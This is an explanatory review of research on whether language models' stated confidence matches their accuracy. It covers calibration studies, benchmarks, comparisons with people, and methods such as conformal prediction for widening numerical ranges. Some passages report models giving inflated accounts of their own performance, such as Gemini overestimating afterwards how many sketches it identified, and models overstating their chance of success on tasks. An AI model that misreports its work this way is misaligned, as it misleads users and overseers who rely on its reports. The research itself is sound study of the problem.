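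*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence rises and falls with internal probabilities in 30 open models, as it should if models are reporting those probabilities. "Linguistic" confidence here means stated confidence, which in the main tests was a rating from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, the study compared each rating with the token probability of the chosen answer. The correlation from question to question averaged only 0.135.

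Stated confidence correlates weakly with token probabilities partly because many models use very little of the rating scale. A model that rates nearly every answer 8 or 10 can't show which ones are doubtful. Token probabilities in post-trained models also bunch up close to 1, which leaves even less variation to compare. Because token probabilities have errors too, the low correlation doesn't prove that stated confidence is inaccurate.

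Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks before the question raised the model's confidence ratings and weakened their link with token probability. Asking the model to base its rating on its internal probabilities made no significant difference. When Zhang and colleagues included sample ratings in the prompt, slightly different numbers worked better than identical ones, which led models to repeat the same rating.

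Even a weak signal can help weigh answers against each other. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues took 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A majority vote was right 73% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence phrases raised this to 75%, and weighting by a rating from 0 to 10 raised it to 78%.

### Whether it is confidence at all

A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to what it will do next than to whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It was then shown its answer again and chose between showing it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

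Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted whether a model would commit to its answer and whether the answer was correct. Across eight models, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. Token probability, adjusted for temperature, predicted the two about equally well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Their stated confidence was worse than a token-based measure at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict when they would decline to answer.

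Kumaran's gap could have a less interesting explanation. If a model commits whenever its confidence passes some threshold, its confidence will predict whether it commits better than whether it is correct, even if that confidence is only a rough estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The rest would have predicted neither commitment nor correctness if it were noise, and both if it were further evidence about the answer. In the four models that did not reason before answering, it predicted commitment (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

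Kumaran also studied the internal activity of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Activity just after the model answered, before it was given the option to decline, predicted whether it would decline with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was correct. Changing the part of this activity specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model declined to answer.

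These results are a reason not to read a model's "90%" as a 90% chance of being right. The figure is better evidence that the model will stick with its answer. The results don't show that "confidence" is the wrong word, because, as Kumaran notes, a subjective estimate of being right can be poor and still count as confidence. People also act on unwarranted confidence, as the bettors in Pitz's experiment did.

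However, stated confidence is sometimes a better guide to correctness than token probability. Kumaran could compare the two in seven tests of models that reason before answering, and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of them. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the last token's probability reflects little of any earlier doubt.

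### With only a chat window

Someone who can only type questions can still combine several of these methods. The steps below come from separate experiments, so their combined effect is uncertain.

1. Ask the question in a new conversation, in neutral words and without praise or criticism. If the chatbot offers a reasoning mode, use it. Ask for the three or four most likely answers, with a probability for each.
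2. Open another new conversation and present the top answer as a proposal, for example: "Someone answered 'the Missouri'. How likely is that to be right, from 0% to 100%?" This avoids ownership bias. Asking "How sure are you?" in the original conversation seems to be a worse choice. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a single guess, its percentages were less well calibrated if they asked for them in a follow-up message.
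3. Ask the original question in four more new conversations, with any memory feature turned off. For a numerical question, decide beforehand how close two figures must be to count as the same. If the model would give a particular answer only half the time, all five attempts will produce it only about 3% of the time, so disagreement is likely to show up.
4. Use the results to decide what to check first. If the answers differ, don't rely on any of them without checking. If they agree, the model is consistent, but it may be consistently wrong. Ignore the percentages if the chatbot gives nearly the same one for every question.

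### With programming access

A developer can do what a chat user can't, which is to find out how often a given confidence score has been right.

1. Collect at least several hundred questions of the kind the system will face, with known answers, and settle on the exact prompt.
2. For each question, record the stated confidence, with the answer presented as a user's, and the agreement among about ten samples. Tian and colleagues found that 20 samples were not meaningfully better than ten. If the provider returns token probabilities, read them after the prompt that produced the answer. For a reasoning model, give them less weight.
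3. Check whether the scores vary at all. In one of Kumaran's tests, more than 98% of Gemma 4's ratings were exactly 100, which makes them useless for sorting. If the scores do vary, use AUROC to see which measure best separates right answers from wrong ones.
4. Convert the best measure into a probability by using part of the data to fit a temperature, or the observed accuracy for each phrase or score. Test the result on the remaining questions. Tian and colleagues found that a fifth of their data, about 200 questions, was enough to fit a fairly stable temperature.
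5. Choose the score below which the system will decline to answer or pass the question to a person. When stated confidence is high but token probability or agreement is low, take more samples or flag the answer.

The developer should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the type of question changes. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing only the prompt moved the average token probability from 0.15 to 0.73, so a cut-off of 0.5 that suited one prompt could reject nearly everything under the other.

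## How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Across the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested in 2026, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. But the models were much too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect.

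### Eleven models on six tests

The researchers preregistered the study, committing to a plan before they analysed the results. They compared five "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length, with six ordinary "chat" models. These included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the results are a better guide to the pattern of errors in current chatbots than to the size of those errors.

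The table gives the average across the eleven models on each test, calculated from the study's results for each model.

| Test | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval | Predicting ages at death | 61% | 53% |
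| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from the US college entrance test | 82% | 94% |

Weighted by the number of questions, these averages come to about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published 88% and 79%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is nine points in both cases.

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models, including o3, solved more than 95% of the puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was 90% confident and right 38% of the time. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which was right 97% of the time but underconfident, at 82%. The puzzle results are the least certain, because only 86 of the 230 puzzles had usable answers from every model.

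On HaluEval, each model estimated the probability that an answer was correct, after a prompt that falsely presented the answer as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates averaged 96% and o3's averaged 54%, while 52% of the answers were correct. Presenting the answers as the models' own may have raised some of these estimates (ownership bias).

### Predicting a lifespan

Most tests can't show exactly how confidence changes with difficulty, because harder questions also tend to differ in subject and wording. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty and little else. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, then estimates the chance that its guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions use margins of 1, 10 or 20 years.

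The correct probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each age i, these give the chance, qᵢ, that a person who reaches that age will die before the next birthday. To die at age i, someone now aged a has to survive every year until then:

P(death at age i) = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁) × qᵢ

If a model guesses 78 as a man's age at death, with a five-year margin, the researchers add up the probabilities of death at each age from 73 to 83. The sum is the confidence the model should have stated. Luck does not affect the accuracy figures, because the researchers score each guess by its exact probability rather than by whether one particular man died in that range.

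With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

This is better evidence of a real hard-easy effect than two-choice quizzes provide, because the researchers set the difficulty themselves, so errors that were as often too high as too low would mostly have cancelled out. The models' confidence changed too little with difficulty.

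Reasoning models did much better than chat models:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of their guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence when a question is 10 points harder | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
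| Confidence figures that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, so both groups guessed about equally well, and the difference in overconfidence can't come from a difference in accuracy.

The fifth row measures the hard-easy effect. If a model always stated the same confidence, its overconfidence would rise by 10 points whenever its accuracy fell by 10 points. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, came very close to this. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the margin.

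Rounding did less harm than the last row might suggest. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a figure by at most 2.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of only 0.04 even though it rounded 90% of the time. How often models rounded also varied within each group. Claude Sonnet 4 gave multiples of 5% on 99% of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 18%, about the rate expected from picking whole percentages at random. On HaluEval, four of the five reasoning models rounded almost every time.

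Some reasoning models seem to have had an advantage on LifeEval because they had memorised the life tables. Another model checked each written explanation for specific table values, and found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But the two Claude reasoning models showed almost no strong evidence of memorised values, and they still had lower ECEs than any of the chat models. The hard-easy effect also remained in the answers with no sign of memorised values.

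### People and models on the same questions

Michael and colleagues tested no people, so their comparison with human overconfidence relies on earlier psychology experiments. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and models the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning questions. A program generated the questions so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each person answered ten questions from a pool of 2,000 and stated a probability of being right.

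People in the study were right 66% of the time and 70% confident, so they were overconfident by four points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and OpenAI's o1 was slightly more accurate, but all five models tested were much more overconfident than people were. Their overconfidence ranged from 20 points for o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, GPT-3.5 was right no more than about 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, so the questions seem to have misled it.

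People and models were both overconfident when they claimed certainty. People who were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, and the three best models were right 80% to 86% of the time. At lower confidence, accuracy fell faster for GPT-4o and o1 than for people. A 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points for these models but only about 5 points for people. Answers that people called a 50:50 guess were right 54% of the time. If one of these models is right 80% of the time when it is "100%" sure, its "90%" answers are right only about 55% of the time.

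Sun and colleagues attribute this to models being unable to detect gaps in their training data. A person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may realise that she knows little about Roman history, but nothing alerts a model to the emperors missing from its training data. Alternatively, models may express most of their doubt within a narrow band near the top of the scale, which would be less worrying. A small drop in confidence would then be very informative, and a developer could correct the figures by checking how often answers at each confidence level have been right.

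In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then change their own. Others could revise their answer without seeing a model's. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, which started at about four points, grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's stated confidence. Showing the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy.

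People who had been least sure of their own answers improved the most in accuracy and also became the most overconfident. Those who had already been fairly sure hardly changed. When the model stated that it was between 80% and 90% sure, its answer made people more confident but not more accurate.

Such help benefits people who only have to give the right answer, because it makes them more accurate. But if they also decide how much money or effort to commit, overconfidence leads them to commit too much. Sun and colleagues show mathematically that the resulting loss can outweigh the gain from being right more often.

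### Predicting a score, before and after

Michael and colleagues suggest asking how many answers in a set will be right, instead of asking for confidence in each one.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) that compared people with four chatbots on tasks including answering trivia questions, predicting the results of American football games and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. People and chatbots did about equally well, and both tended to predict scores that were too high. When people were asked afterwards how many they thought they had got right, they lowered their estimates. Cash gives the example of someone who predicts 18 correct answers, gets 15 and then guesses 16. The chatbots, asked the same question, did not lower their estimates and, if anything, raised them.

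Google's Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT-4 identified an average of 12.5, about as many as people did.

However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) summarises the same study as finding that the chatbots' predictions were typically at least as accurate as people's. The clearer difference is that only people learned something from doing the task.

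These tasks also differ from looking up a fact. Oppenheimer said that a chatbot asked for London's population would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence. That may be too generous, but a chatbot that can look up a figure has evidence it lacks when it guesses who will win an Oscar.

### Whether models know which tasks they can do

An AI agent carrying out tasks for a user needs to know beforehand whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then separately had them try. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and better at making this distinction. The OpenAI and Llama models showed no such trend.

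The researchers then tested whether models could learn from failure. They offered a model nine programming jobs, one at a time. It could decline a job, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. On average, a model that accepted every job would break even, and one that perfectly predicted its own success would make 50 cents per offer.

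Between these extremes, the expected profit per offer is

profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that predicts its own success only roughly, accepting 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the others, would make 15 cents per offer. A model so overconfident that it accepts nearly every task would earn almost nothing from its ability to tell solvable tasks from the others.

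By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious and was accepting only about half. Its profits rose mostly because of this caution, since its stated confidence had dropped only slightly and it was no better at telling the tasks apart. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as often as before and made roughly nothing. All the models still put their average chance of success above 50%, even after failing about half the time. Their decisions were reasonable given the probabilities they stated, so the main problem was that those probabilities were too high.

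In the last experiment, models attempted 500 longer software tasks and, after each step, estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models predicted success significantly better after submitting their work than at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others, though they had on LifeEval. Perhaps working out a probability from knowledge of lifespans is a different skill from noticing that one's own work is going wrong.

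### Newer models on very hard questions

More recent figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors created it because models were already getting more than 90% on popular tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Models answer each question and state their confidence.

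Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a calibration error for most models on its leaderboard. This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging:

calibration error = 100 × √( Σ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never smaller than the ECE from the same bins. This means an error of 20 here can't be compared directly with an ECE of 0.20 elsewhere.

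For comparison, the table also shows the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy whose stated confidence was always 100%. The names of the lower entries come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always "100%" sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's first entry | 54.8% | 39 | 45.2 |
| Leaderboard's second entry | 46.5% | 20 | 53.5 |
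| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 75.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's stated confidence was barely better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty on every question. The second entry was just as accurate but had less than half the calibration error, so a model can be fairly well calibrated even when it gets most questions wrong.

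The way the organisers chose the questions makes overconfidence more likely. Contributors submitted more than 70,000, and only the 13,000 or so that leading models got wrong went on to human review. The selection kept questions on topics unfamiliar to a model, where its confidence might be low, but also questions with a tempting wrong answer, where its confidence will be high. Human quizzes that include deceptive questions have the same problem.

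Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer that it gives with high confidence may be marked wrong. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The organisers have since released revised versions.

Calibration error will probably fall as models learn more, even if they get no better at judging their own answers. The first models tested on HLE typically got less than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80. Claude Fable 5.2 now gets about 80% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. At that accuracy, a model that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error of about 20. To see whether a model's judgment of its own answers has improved, a reader can compare it with another model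 of similar accuracy, or check how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Answering or declining

Another test, AA-Omniscience, measures whether models decline to answer when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, with 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't search for answers, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the main scores are:

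accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

In the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% or so were partly correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%.

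Only about 12% of Fable's replies were wrong, even though its hallucination rate was 57%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right.

A model whose answers are less reliable can therefore have a lower hallucination rate. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, while a second gets 20 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 72. The first has a hallucination rate of 60% and the second 10%, but when the first model answers, it is right 94% of the time, compared with 71% for the second. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard.

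The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration, since models taking the test never state how sure they are. Even a perfectly calibrated model could have the worst possible rate. An answer with probability q of being right changes the net score by q − (1 − q) on average, which is a gain whenever q is above 50%. If a model is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, it should answer everything to get the highest net score. It would then get 40% wrong and decline nothing, for a hallucination rate of 100%.

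The hallucination rate shows how readily a model guesses. That matters to users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, but they should consider accuracy too. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both got 39% right, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 was therefore the better choice for those users, because it was as accurate and guessed less.

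### Which comparisons with people are fair

Sun and colleagues offer the fairest comparison here, at least for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. People and models answered the same kind of question in the same format and were about equally accurate, but the people were much less overconfident. However, the study used only one, unusual kind of question, and all five models are now old. Each model is also closer to one respondent than to a population, since repeating the test gives nearly the same answers. In five repeats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time.

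People and models can be equally accurate overall and still find different questions hard. Across the questions, the correlation between people's average confidence and the models' was only 0.08. A researcher could make the models look overconfident by picking questions that people find easy, or do the opposite by picking questions that suit the models. Drawing questions at random from a subject that users ask about would avoid favouring either.

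Cash and Oppenheimer's comparison of how people and chatbots estimate their own scores is fair where the two scored similarly, as people and ChatGPT-4 did on the sketches. Gemini failed at almost every drawing, and no one has shown how people would rate themselves after doing that badly, so it's unclear whether Gemini's striking result on that task sets it apart from people.

People's 90% ranges miss about half the time, while the eleven models were overconfident by only nine points, but this doesn't show that models are better calibrated than people. The models gave probabilities, which people also judge better than ranges, so a fair comparison would need ranges from the models too. The models' nine points also can't be compared with the three points of the geopolitical forecasters whom Moore and Swift studied, because the questions were completely different.

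Humanity's Last Exam can't settle the matter either, even if experts took it. Its questions were chosen because models failed them, and people would probably also look badly overconfident on a test of questions that had already fooled people.

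## How to get usable ranges for numerical answers from a model

Language models usually give ranges that are too narrow. In three recent studies, models stated ranges with 90% to 99% confidence, but only 9% to 79% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the study and the model. This error is usually much larger than the one Michael and colleagues found for percentages on single answers. A clearer request can help, and anyone with a set of past questions and answers can work out how much wider the ranges need to be.

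### Powers of ten

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that ask for rough estimates of things nobody is likely to have measured, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is always a whole power of ten, in this case 10¹³. Models had to give a range from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ, where L and U are whole numbers, and could make L equal to U to express near certainty.

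The researchers tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI, on 500 questions. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. The requested confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Alpert and Raiffa had found much the same with their students.

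GPT-4o mini did better when the researchers ignored the range it stated and used its token probabilities. They selected whole numbers, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reached the target. Coverage rose to 85% for 90% ranges and 90% for 99% ranges. This method suits answers that fit in one token. The other two companies didn't provide enough token probabilities to try it.

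### A distribution without its tails

Epstein and colleagues suggest that models have a "perception tunnel". On this theory, a model's knowledge implies a spread of possible answers, but the model uses only one slice of it each time someone asks. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, but its position is random. The model then gives a correct range for the slice, as if nothing lay outside it.

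Suppose the full spread runs evenly from 0 to 100 and β is 66%. The model might use the slice from 10 to 76 on one occasion and the slice from 30 to 96 on another. A 99% range then covers 99% of the slice but only 65% of the full spread. If the full spread is itself well calibrated,

coverage = stated confidence × β

With the same β, 90% ranges would have 59% coverage, so the tunnel theory fits the nearly flat results. But a model that gave the same range at every confidence level would also produce flat results. Asking for 50% ranges would help separate the two explanations, because the tunnel theory predicts 33% coverage and a fixed range would still give about 65%. FermiEval didn't ask for 50% ranges; its lowest confidence level was 90%.

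The theory implies that users can get a better range by asking the same question many times. For a 90% range, the user takes the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the model's full spread if the theory is right, but they did not test it on models.

Even then, the full spread may be centred on the wrong value. Zou and Liu (*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, 2026) repeatedly asked two models how strongly various features predict an outcome such as a house price. The errors in the repeated answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. Treating 20 similar answers as independent evidence therefore gives a range that is far too narrow.

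A developer with access to a model's internal activity can estimate the spread of its answers without asking it the same question repeatedly, according to *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026). The method's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own answers, but this doesn't show how often the ranges would contain the true value.

### Health, personality and labour statistics

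In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and the job market, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from raw data so that the models would be unlikely to have seen the exact figures. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

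Larger models did better. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose typical error was about four times as large. But GPT-5.2, the largest OpenAI reasoning model in the study, reached only 20%.

More reasoning made the ranges wider but did not significantly improve accuracy or coverage overall. Gemini 3 Pro's median error was lower with little reasoning (16%) than with more (21%), but with little reasoning it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions, and those were probably harder than the rest.

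Hobor and colleagues also gave some of the models web search, in a small trial with 25 questions from each of the four datasets. Search made the answers less accurate overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that search interferes with a model's knowledge from training. A simpler possibility is that the exact statistics weren't online, so the models relied too much on figures for a different group or year.

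Search was more useful in a test of forecasting. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. The share of ranges that contained the correct answer varied from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Search helped the weaker models most. In a separate comparison without search, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's share from 65% to 73% but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

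### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What models estimated | Stated confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions, to the nearest power of ten | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Health, personality and labour statistics | 95% | 9–44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Figures in future news | 90% | 62–79% |

Hobor's models were newer than Epstein's and most were more capable, so differences in the models can't account for Hobor's much worse results. The difference between 95% and 99% confidence can't account for much of the gap either, since the confidence level hardly mattered in FermiEval.

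One likely reason is that FermiEval allows larger errors. To the nearest power of ten, 12 and 30 are both 10, so a model that estimated 12 when the truth was 30 would be scored as exactly right. In Hobor's study, a model that estimated 12% when the truth was 30% would need a very wide range to avoid a miss. Errors of this size were common on American health data, where the models' median estimate was 18% and the true median was 40%.

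The wording of the request may also have mattered. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually covers only the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone. If 40% of 5,000 people say yes, that interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of 40%. A model that imitates such reports will put a very narrow range around a guess.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used some of the same sources of health and labour data but specified which uncertainty to report. It asked models for a probability distribution that reflected their uncertainty about the population figure, "not the variation across individual observations". For the best models, more than 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the estimate, roughly a 95% range. These models were older than Hobor's, so the clearer request may account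 for much of the difference. But *OpenEstimate* also asked for a whole distribution instead of two limits, and the questions weren't identical.

Hobor and colleagues think the problem may be a fundamental limitation in how language models represent uncertainty. More recent results make that less likely. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six models predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans, and prompted them to allow for uncertainty about the real effect and for sampling error. For five models, including GPT-6 Astra, the 80% ranges contained the actual result 75% to 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was 65%.

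Coverage seems to depend on the type of question and the prompt as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage was 16 points below its target in QuantSightBench but at most about five points below in Vivalt's study. Vivalt's coverage figures are fairly uncertain because they come from only 21 to 36 papers, depending on the model.

A user should therefore name a confidence level and explain what the range has to cover. For example, the prompt could say, "Give a low figure and a high figure such that you think there is a 5% chance the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance it is above the high one. Allow for everything that could make your estimate wrong, not just sampling error." Just naming a confidence level raised GPT-5.4's coverage in QuantSightBench from 68% to 75%.

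Both people and models tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but these studies can't show which are worse because their tasks differed. People's 90% ranges contain the truth about half the time, but most of the people tested answered trivia questions from memory. The forecasting models, which also gave 90% ranges, could search the news. One question asked how many deaths in the June 2025 Air India crash had been confirmed by October, and the articles the models could search would already have reported a toll. FermiEval asked for 99% ranges and accepted answers to the nearest power of ten. Hobor's questions were about obscure statistics, which people might estimate even less well.

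### Scoring width and misses together

Because coverage takes no account of width, Epstein and colleagues also use the Winkler interval score. It is the same rule that could be used to pay people for honest ranges, with a charge for width and a penalty for misses:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the true value

Here α is 1 minus the stated confidence, so 2/α is 20 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. FermiEval applies the formula to the exponents of the powers of ten. If a model's 90% range for the Pennsylvania pennies is 10¹⁰ to 10¹², the width is 2 and the range misses the answer, 10¹³, by 1, so the score is 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. A range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ contains the answer, so its score is just its width, 5.

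The factor of 20 makes an honest 90% range score best. Raising the upper limit slightly always adds the extra width to the penalty, but it also subtracts 20 times that width whenever the true value is higher still. This is worth doing until the chance of a higher value falls to one in twenty, which is where the top of a 90% range should be.

Scores for different confidence levels aren't comparable, because the same miss is penalized ten times as heavily at 99% confidence. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms before scoring, so that questions with answers in the billions don't dominate the average. By their score, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.4, although both models' ranges contained the correct answer about 75% of the time.

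### Widening ranges with past errors

Conformal prediction is a method that uses a model's past errors to set the width of its future ranges. It works even if the model's own confidence is useless. To get 90% ranges:

1. Collect 99 past questions of the kind the model will face, with known answers. Ask the model for its best estimate on each, using the same prompt that will be used later.
2. Compute each error as a ratio on a log scale, |log₁₀(true value / estimate)|. If the true value is 1,000, an estimate of 500 has an error of 0.3, and so does an estimate of 2,000.
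3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. Since 10 to the power 0.6 is about 4, divide and multiply each new estimate by 4. An estimate of 1,000,000 becomes a range from 250,000 to 4,000,000.

The new question's error brings the total number of errors to a hundred. If the new question is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th (largest). It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the range contains the true value.

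With n past questions, the error to use is the one ranked

k = (n + 1) × confidence, rounded up

A 90% range needs at least nine questions, and with exactly nine, the user takes the largest error. A 95% range needs at least 19. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, but 15 is too few for a 95% range because the formula would require the 16th smallest of 15 errors.

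The example widens every estimate by the same factor. Epstein and colleagues instead moved both ends of each model's stated range outwards by the same amount. This brought coverage close to the target and cut the average Winkler score for 99% ranges from about 293 to 119, so the better coverage more than made up for the extra width.

Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to the width of the model's stated range. This makes sense if a model gives wider ranges when it knows less, as Vivalt and Qin and Andriushchenko both found. Coverage again came close to the target in most cases. Hobor and colleagues say that the ranges had to become two to five times as wide, but their formula extends the new range by two to five old widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide.

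Such large corrections help less when the estimates themselves are badly wrong, because the ranges may become too wide to be useful. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models estimated causal effects from data. Of the 95% ranges that missed the true effect, about 72% were centred close to it but were too narrow, and another 27% came from estimates that were well off.

### What the guarantee requires

Conformal prediction assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the ranges. If a developer sets the ranges using well-known facts that the model has memorised, the errors on those facts will be tiny and the ranges for unfamiliar questions will be far too narrow. Changing the model or the prompt afterwards can cause the same problem.

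*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested conformal 90% ranges on AI systems that predict the effects of actions. The ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time when new cases resembled the old ones, 81.6% after a moderate change in conditions and 69.0% after a larger one. Giving more weight to the old cases most like the new ones brought the figure back to about 91% or 92%. This works only if the developer can tell how the new cases differ and has enough similar old ones.

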